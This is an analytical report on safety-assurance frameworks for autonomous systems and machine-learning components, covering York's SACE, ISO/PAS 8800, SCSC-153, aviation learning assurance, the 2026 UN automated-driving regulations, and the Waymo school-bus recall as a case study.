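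In the 2022 issue, the verification log served as both the plan for this work and the record of it. Version 1.1 separates them. The plan specifies the tests, the results required and the reasons for both, while the log records who did what, when, and which problems they fixed. A reviewer can compare the two to see whether the team quietly changed a test after a poor result.

The argument pattern now includes claims that the team carried out its tests and proofs in a trustworthy way. Developers who rely on simulation must justify why their models are valid and explain how all the verification activities together provide enough evidence. A smaller change, in Stage 3, makes the definition of "sufficiently safe" an explicit part of the safe operating concept.

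Other parts of the guidance are out of date. It refers readers to UL 4600, but misprints the name as "UL4000" and cites the first edition. It also still says that planned case studies will provide fuller examples. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024), a survey of York's methods, acknowledged that engineers had used AMLAS more widely than SACE, so there is less experience to show how well SACE works in practice.

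### "Sufficiently safe" comes from outside

Nearly every claim in SACE's patterns depends on the system being "sufficiently" safe or a risk being "sufficiently" controlled, but the guidance does not define what counts as sufficient, so engineers have to supply a definition. The top-level diagram has a place for an argument that the definition is acceptable, but SACE provides no pattern for that argument.

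Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons for leaving this definition out. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a similar machine under human control, so a direct comparison could mislead. Autonomy also brings new risks, which have to be weighed against its safety benefits. The definition also raises ethical questions and depends on the law and the type of product.

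A consultation by the UK Law Commission illustrates the difficulty of deciding how safe an autonomous system should be. It asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority. Judging the car in specific scenarios instead might spread the risk more fairly. Koopman's limits for each group of road users have a similar purpose.

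In the roundabout example, engineers could set the car to stop whenever it detects anything that might be a cyclist. It would hit fewer cyclists, but it would also stop unnecessarily more often, and more vehicles would run into the back of it. Stage 2 identifies both hazards but does not specify how many additional rear-end collisions would be acceptable to avoid hitting one cyclist, or how often the car may pull out in front of a cyclist.

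McDermid and colleagues at York have a separate method for part of this, an ethics argument structured like a safety case. It covers benefits, harms, human autonomy, fairness and transparency, and helps people reason about what counts as acceptably safe, but it does not supply a number. A company could take a number from one of the families of acceptance criteria in ISO 21448, though it would still have to choose which family to use. In 2022, SACE said that detailed guidance on the question would come in a separate document, and version 1.1 says the same.

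McDermid and colleagues also concede that York's approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

### Components, groups and life after release

SACE stops at the requirements for a system's main parts. It does not cover how engineers develop individual components, learned or conventional.

SACE also deals with one autonomous system at a time. Engineers have to consider other machines the system might meet, but not the additional risks that arise when several systems work together. Osborne and colleagues planned to extend their decision analysis to groups of robots.

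The largest thing SACE leaves out is safety management after deployment. Its top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but all of SACE's activities take place before release. If a runtime monitor showed that the car was making more needless stops at roundabouts each month, SACE would have no process for deciding how to respond. The company would need to add one, perhaps based on UL 4600's safety performance indicators, to support the top claim.

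## Later rules for learned components: ISO/PAS 8800, SCSC-153 and aviation guidance

SACE passes its requirements down to component developers. Engineers building learned components had little official help, because ISO 21448's annex on machine learning is optional and AMLAS is academic guidance. In a survey published in November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that car standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life of a system. ISO, the Safety-Critical Systems Club and the aviation authorities have each tried to provide the missing guidance.

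### ISO/PAS 8800: from the car's hazards to the data

ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came out in 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, like the first version of ISO 21448. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, it applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model whose behaviour could contribute to the risk. The two older standards therefore identify the hazards, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers what the people building the model have to do about them.

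Developers begin with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements. They draw these from the functions the vehicle's design assigns to the AI system, the inputs it will receive, the results of safety analysis, and any insufficiencies found in operation. They also consider general properties, such as robustness. Then they prepare the data, build the model, and test it first by itself and then inside the larger system. After release, they monitor it and need a plan for responding to unacceptable risks.

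Datasets have their own lifecycle, from requirements and design through to maintenance. Developers must look for gaps in the data that could make the system unsafe, and must link each AI safety requirement to the matching data requirements in both directions. If the car must recognise pedestrians in low sun, a reviewer should be able to trace that requirement to a data requirement for low-sun images, and back. The dataset lifecycle covers supervised learning, unsupervised learning (which uses no labels) and a mixture of the two, but not reinforcement learning.

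In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) observe that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify or measure it. For example, developers must create artificial edge cases to expose weaknesses in the data and the model, but they choose the method. The York researchers propose one in which a language model on a laptop writes scenarios, a second model criticises them, and a simulator runs the improved versions, with the results guiding the next batch.

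### A harmless rating and a hazardous part

ISO/PAS 8800 can only help with components that someone has recognised as safety-relevant. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers often exempt perception software that ISO 26262 rates QM. Their example is a hands-off driving feature that is rated QM but could cause severe injuries. Its software could mistake an ordinary road for a nearby motorway and offer to steer.

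The engineers gave this hazard the same severity and controllability ratings under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They also rated exposure low, which lowers the result to QM in ISO 26262's table. The low exposure rating makes no difference under ISO 21448, so the hazard stays on the list under that standard.

In this theoretical exercise, the engineers did not measure how often the software would mistake one road for the other. They assumed that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. Their narrower point still holds. A QM rating concerns the risk from faults, so it is no reason to exempt a part from the search for functional insufficiencies.

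They went on to derive AI safety requirements for the software that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. These include:

- Reliability: at least 99% of its judgements are correct by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation.
- Robustness: accuracy falls by less than 1% when the GPS position is five metres out, the camera image is noisy or there is light to moderate rain.
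- Fairness: accuracy varies by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.
- Fallback: the software calculates its confidence at least five times a second, and if the score drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second.

Testers could check every item, which is an advance on asking for "robust" software. The figures are harder to defend, because Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept and do not explain where the numbers came from. The two limits in the reliability requirement are also far apart. At five judgements a second, ten hours of driving contain 180,000 judgements, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, compared with one under the other limit.

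### SCSC-153: objectives without a method

SCSC-153 covers autonomous systems in every industry. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG) published the fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in 2024. The document focuses on systems that use machine learning, which the group considers the hardest to assure. It lists objectives without tying them to a particular development method, lifecycle or safety argument structure.

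The breadth of the audience explains this choice. A drone company and a hospital equipment maker may develop software quite differently, so a fixed procedure that suited one could be useless to the other. The drawback is vagueness. SASWG acknowledges that it sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and expects users to describe and justify their interpretations. If an objective called for suitable test data, the drone company would have to say which weather and landscapes the data should cover, and justify its answer.

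An engineer could use AMLAS to produce the evidence and SCSC-153 to look for omissions. The objectives in SCSC-153 also give a company and its regulator a common agenda. But the document leaves out the details of certification, covers the law only briefly, and does not cover organisation-wide matters such as staff competence. As with UL 4600, much depends on whether the reviewer is able and willing to reject a weak justification.

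### Aviation: assuring the learning process

Aviation had stricter software standards to adapt. These call for engineers to trace code back to requirements and to show that their tests have exercised all of it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that the coverage check is worthless for a neural network because every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

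The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which requires developers to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting model has to meet its requirements, cope with disturbed inputs and generalise, which means performing well on inputs it has not seen. EASA asks for numerical bounds on how well the model generalises. Developers also have to define and check the quality of their data, test the model on an independent dataset, and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not made it worse.

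Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The W is meant to connect the work on the model to the aircraft's requirements at both ends of the process.

SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are jointly writing a similar standard. It will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee writing it, formed in 2019, took account of both AMLAS and UL 4600.

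The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual applications. Collins Aerospace, for example, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose it as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and an error would have minor consequences. Collins supplied evidence about the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

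The FAA also worries that the draft joint standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the expected error and the effect of small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would save money if Europe and America accepted the same evidence, so they have an obvious interest in a compromise. The FAA's concern is sound, though, because a team can follow a careful training process and still produce a poor model.

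### Learning that stops before approval

Aviation equipment is graded by the consequences of its failure, and level A, the highest, is for failures that could be catastrophic. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) goes no higher than level C and accepts only supervised learning that takes place offline, before the equipment enters service. EASA set the same initial limits, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on levels A and B. If car regulators copied these limits, they would probably have to reject the learned pedestrian detectors in driverless cars, because a failure could kill someone.

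The FAA's first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which adapts in use. Developers can still replace a model, but they have to repeat part of the assurance work. In Europe, even if they move an unchanged model to a different computer, they must analyze which assurance objectives to reassess, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly requires a modified AI system in a car to be approved again before it returns to operation.

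Most of the aviation material remains provisional. The joint committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025, and it aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026 but missed that date. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

EASA's guidance is ahead of its rules. EASA (2026) sorts applications by the human role: at Level 1 the AI assists people, at Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions under their oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them, to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments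 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual parts of aviation.

EASA (2026) opened a broader guidance paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, systems based on explicit logic, and Level 3, including operations with no human user present. EASA said the previous issue, from March 2024, was not definitive guidance but that applicants could use it to prepare for approval.

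### From a limit on accidents to a required accuracy

SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Someone must then set the thresholds, but there is no agreed way to derive them from the number of accidents people will tolerate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into learning assurance, and none on which tools and methods to use. ISO/PAS 8800 and SCSC-153 leave developers with much the same problem.

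For the hands-off feature, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a limit of one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the software would meet the limit only if no more than one in 1,000 false classifications led to such an event. That fraction depends on how many drivers accept the offer to steer, how closely they watch the road and how sharply the road bends, which the network's accuracy does not measure.

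The engineers propose testing the system and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This is sensible, but it relies on measuring the risk directly. By the Poisson formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one event per million kilometres takes three million kilometres without an event, and the changed system would need a new test.

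A safety case can make the problem more manageable by arguing for two acceptance criteria separately. For example, an automated guided vehicle that carries materials around a factory might need a learned component that recognises when someone signals that they are giving way. This would let it share the floor with people as flexibly as a forklift driver does. The dangerous error is detecting this signal when nobody has made it.

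The first criterion, ALARP, is too weak on its own. A network that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be unfit to drive a car. The second criterion is therefore a fixed limit, such as no more than one false signal in N cases, which the company might base on the record of human forklift drivers. A fixed limit alone gives a company that has met it no reason to adopt better technology later, but ALARP does.

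Each criterion needs its own evidence. Careful training and repeated analysis help show that the developers did what was practicable. Only a final test, on representative data the developers have not used before, can show that the component meets the limit. Keeping the two criteria separate makes it harder for a company to present a thorough development process as proof of a low error rate, which is close to the FAA's concern.

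The separation does not determine N. Suppose the factory will tolerate one collision per million encounters in which a person has not given way, and one in 50 false signals ends in a collision. The factory can then tolerate one false signal per 20,000 such encounters, so N is 20,000. If the company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing an inadequate component, it needs about 184,000 test cases without a false signal.

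Even a passing result could be misleading if the average masked a local failure, as it did with SMIRK's construction worker. For example, the component might misread anyone who waves to a colleague, and so fail often in a workshop where many people wave.

The fraction of errors that end in a collision can also change after the test. Workers who have seen the vehicle stop for them for a year may no longer look up when it approaches. If one false signal in ten then led to a collision, N would rise to 100,000, and the same network would need to be five times as accurate.

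## The UN regulation on automated driving: a safety case required by law

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the York methods are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted rules that make a safety case a legal condition for approving an automated vehicle. The rules apply to vehicles that can perform the whole driving task, with or without a person ready to take over, and exclude driver assistance. They cover cars, buses, trucks and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

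### One set of rules under two treaties

WP.29 voted twice because its members belong to two overlapping treaties and disagree about who should check a vehicle before it goes on sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, explains that the European Union requires an authority to test and approve each type of vehicle before sale (known as type approval), while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles.

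UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that relies on type approval. More than half of that agreement's 62 parties voted on the regulation, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A manufacturer with an approval from one of these countries can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 sets the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The 13 countries that voted for the GTR included the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

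The GTR binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to begin that process but may notify WP.29 in writing that it cannot adopt the text.

Regulation No. 185 needs no such step in the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations notified the parties that they had six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote, which the treaty procedure does not allow. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so they would work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

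### From the company's processes to the vehicle

In March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces the session report. WP.29 could instead have written a driving test with a pass mark.

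A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, the audited company processes that keep its products safe throughout their life. These include a safety policy, clear responsibilities, risk management, staff training and control over suppliers. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, internal and external. Audits can reveal problems that no vehicle test would, such as the inadequate safety culture that contributed to the Tempe crash. Audits also matter after a software update, when someone has to check whether the old safety case still holds.

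The manufacturer then has to show that its test methods are credible. It must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and explain where its simulator is and isn't accurate.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objected that the draft GTR covered even the qualifications of individuals working on the simulation. Staff qualifications are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Comparing the simulator's results with test-track results would test its accuracy more directly.

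The manufacturer then prepares a safety case for each driving feature, so a car with a motorway mode and a city mode would need two. Each safety case describes the system and its ODD, explains how the design controls the hazards, and sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the residual risk is not unreasonable. The argument has to cover ordinary driving, critical situations and system failures.

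The draft also required an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance pointed out that the draft did not specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. UL 4600 also accepts an assessor employed by the developer.

Finally, the authority audits the management system, evaluates the test methods and assesses the safety case. It can also run its own confirmatory tests. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer that fails to convince the authority gets no approval.

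Some of these checks are still poorly defined. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom listed mismatches between the duties in Regulation No. 185 and its section on assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The United Kingdom asked whether to align the section, simplify it or remove it. Until WP.29 decides, two authorities could check different things and each issue approvals that the other must accept.

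### Hazards the manufacturer must find, and rules it cannot argue away

The manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance complained that the draft gave no guidance on how many scenarios were enough, which left companies with no clear point at which to stop testing. ISO 21448 has the same problem with its unknown hazardous scenarios, and the UN rules do not solve it.

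They do offer some help from outside the company, in an annex that lists how pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave. This serves much the same purpose as UL 4600's prompts. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed defining animals as road users. Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the decision.

UL 4600 lets a developer depart from almost any prompt if it can justify doing so, but the UN rules also contain fixed requirements for driving behaviour. Sidley quotes a requirement that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the Alliance quotes another that it "shall comply with traffic rules". These are close to the limits Koopman wanted alongside an average, such as no unjustified breaches of traffic law.

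Another fixed rule in the draft, which would have applied to the Cruise accident in San Francisco, requires a vehicle to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. Under this rule, Cruise's engineers would not have needed to foresee that a pedestrian could be trapped under the car. The Alliance objects that in much of the United States help may take a long time to arrive. A car stopped in a fast lane could cause a second crash, so the rule gives up some safety in those cases to prevent a hazard that developers have already missed once.

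Unlike UL 4600, the UN rules also cover the person behind the wheel. If a feature relies on someone to take over, the draft required the car to keep checking that this person was awake and correctly seated. If nobody takes over, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", for example by stopping in its lane or on the shoulder. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stronger warnings and a gradual transfer of control. Under their proposal, the car could take back full control if the person was not steering safely.

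### Reporting after release

The manufacturer still has duties after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three tiers of reporting in the draft GTR. The manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant occurrences, and report periodically on broader trends. It must also investigate occurrences and use the findings to update its list of hazards.

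The Alliance objects to the reporting thresholds. An injury counts if the person needs "medical attention", which it says could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A crash also counts if the vehicle has to be towed, although a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. Both complaints are fair about individual crashes. But minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so they can reveal a problem much earlier, and an authority can ignore a trivial report more easily than it can find out about a crash that nobody reported.

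Consumer Reports wants reports to include the miles driven in automated mode, because ten injuries in one million miles would be alarming, while ten in 100 million would be much better than most people would expect from human drivers. It also wants to know whether the car had left its ODD and whether a remote operator was helping. Without those details, an authority could see that crashes were rising but couldn't tell why.

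Each vehicle must carry a recorder for investigators. A late amendment to the draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

WP.29's experts are also considering safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600. In October, the European Commission presented a test of two of them, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means that a randomly chosen crash would rate as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. These results are useful, but the records come from human drivers, and an automated car may keep a safe distance from the car ahead and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

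Neither indicator would help much if a bad update affected every car at once. The Commission has therefore proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The UN rules set an acceptance criterion in words, whereas UL 4600 and SACE leave the acceptable level of risk to whoever writes the safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the central principle that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

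This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but harder to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers and nobody keeps separate figures for the competent and careful ones.

WP.29's experts are writing a guidance and interpretation document to help authorities apply the rules. A July 2026 proposal for the document treats the careful driver as a general concept. The manufacturer should explain how it determined and applied the concept, taking account of national differences. It may compare the car with a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour, or do both, and the authority should not presume that one approach is better. The authority therefore judges the manufacturer's reasoning without having its own figure for comparison.

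A reference driver can be a simple model with a reaction time and a braking rate. Suppose a child steps into the road 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, and every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes about 29 metres. A driver who reacts in one second travels 20 metres before braking and stops just in time, while one who takes 1.5 seconds travels 30 metres before braking and hits the child at about 39 km/h.

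If the automated car takes 1.2 seconds to react, it needs about 53 metres to stop and hits the child at roughly 22 km/h. It does worse than the first driver and better than the second, so whether it passes depends on which reaction time the manufacturer has chosen for a "competent" driver.

An authority using a behaviour-based approach would ask whether a careful driver would have been doing 72 km/h with children near the road. This may matter more than the reaction time, but it is even harder to quantify. A diligent authority would want both approaches and would ask how the result changed under less convenient assumptions.

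The guidance would also arrive after Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force. The drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes at a July meeting in Brussels. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for WP.29 to consider the text in November and possibly adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation's due date. Adopting the guidance would not add any obligations.

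### Where consumers and carmakers agree

Consumer Reports and the Alliance want nearly opposite remedies, but both told NHTSA in February 2026 that the driver standard lacked an objective measure. The Alliance still supported ratifying the GTR, but quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

Consumer Reports wants an independent party to examine the manufacturer's claims. Otherwise, it warns, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and the company alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough for public roads. This could happen if the United States adopted the safety case without the checks that come with type approval. The warning applies less to Regulation No. 185, which requires an authority to assess the case before the vehicle is sold, although an authority short of time or expertise could still approve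 a weak case.

The Alliance says that no jurisdiction yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for, and it worries about long delays with no fixed timetable or appeal. It would prefer regulators to audit documents and put most of their effort into monitoring after release. Its members would gain from getting to market sooner, but the mismatches the United Kingdom found suggest that the authorities do still have a good deal of preparation to do.

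The Alliance proposes replacing the careful-driver standard with "absence of unreasonable risk", which it points out fits ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. American regulators know the phrase well because it appears in the law on vehicle defects. But it is no more exact than the standard the Alliance criticises. A company would still have to decide how many collisions were unreasonable, and would have to do so without the comparison to a careful driver, the only one that gives the phrase some meaning.

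The Alliance has a stronger argument about lawsuits. In American courts, an injured person's lawyers could demand the safety case and use its list of weaknesses against the manufacturer. A company that fears this may write a less candid safety case, and reviewers need candour to find the gaps. The companies behind SMIRK had a similar fear. The Alliance asks for legal protection for internal safety analyses. This protection would encourage honesty but could also hide evidence from victims.

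Carmakers also want their existing work to count towards compliance. The Alliance says that the required management system overlaps heavily with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and standards on cybersecurity and risk management, and asks authorities to accept compliance with those standards as proof. UL 4600 is a closer match for the rest of the UN scheme, because both use a structured argument, independent review and safety performance indicators. Yet when the drafters proposed further reading on these indicators in July, the five documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists did not include UL 4600. All five came from SAE International or an industry consortium on automated vehicles.

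### Learned components under neutral rules

The UN rules are meant to be "technology neutral", so the same requirements apply to a trained network and to hand-written code. Regulators therefore don't have to rewrite the rules whenever engineers change their methods, but the rules also give much less detail than AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 on what counts as good training data. A manufacturer could use either document for that part of its safety case.

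The draft GTR contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a request from associations of carmakers and suppliers to clarify it. WP.29 had already adopted general advice on AI in 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), software updates from AI must not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer goes back to certification.

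"End-to-end" driving, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions, is the harder case. Japan raised it in October 2026. Such a system may handle unusual traffic more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. That would weaken the reporting scheme, which relies on manufacturers being able to learn from each crash. A safety case is also difficult to build in the usual way, because the system has no separate components, such as a pedestrian detector, to test. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

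The Netherlands has suggested regulating how companies handle AI, through an audited management system for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal cites ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve each updated model. This is attractive because models are updated often, but the FAA's concern about judging the process more than the finished model also applies. Authorities would at least need new test results for each significant update.

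A new expert group starts work on these questions in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### China, Britain and the United States

China has already turned the ideas in the GTR into binding law. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes the country's first mandatory standard for cars at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the car needs no help within set limits. Its benchmark, a "qualified and attentive" human driver, is nearly the same as the GTR's. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk if the driver does not respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules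 built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions, according to the same source.

Britain is writing its own Statement of Safety Principles to guide how it authorises and monitors automated vehicles. ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, summarises the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. The last resembles Koopman's demand that no group face substantially more danger. ITS UK supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical rules on evidence, much as the American commenters did.

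The United States voted for the GTR, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write it into its regulations. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, but a safety case is an argument. The Alliance suggests putting any safety case requirement in a separate kind of regulation, like those that already require companies to keep records and report crashes.

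For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it invited comments on a list of possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment period is due to close a year later. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. Unless that or another law adds a review before sale, an American company can certify its own car and put it on the road before any federal official has read its safety case.

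## How the frameworks differ on one failure: robotaxis passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals go off, because a child may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses, then passed them too early.

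### A correct stop and a wrong start

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. The priority features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

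The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. On the same date in Atlanta, a robotaxi came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus near children getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta case (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

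The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses' stop arms. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) reports 19 incidents of Waymo robotaxis passing the district's stopped buses between 19 August and 14 November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six more incidents.

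Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. If these are among the 19, they happened before the rollout finished, perhaps in cars still running the old version. Later incidents are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence that the problem continued. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software around the district's buses in December.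 Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March.

Investigators have published details of only one of the later cases, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The assistant's wrong answer was a human error, whereas the original defect was in the software.

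In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The agency says most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, but it kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

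On 30 November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two other problems, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure to stay stopped resembles the school-bus defect, though its cause may differ.

### What the crash record can show

Despite the school bus failures, Waymo's overall crash record compares well with that of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks, and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The study took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA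 requires and matched the human figures by place, road type and vehicle type. This matching avoids the worst of the unfair comparisons that Koopman and Widen warn about.

But these data end almost seven months before the August release, so they contain no information about the defect. More recent crash figures would not help much either, because a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone, and only a tiny share of the miles driven involve a stopped school bus.

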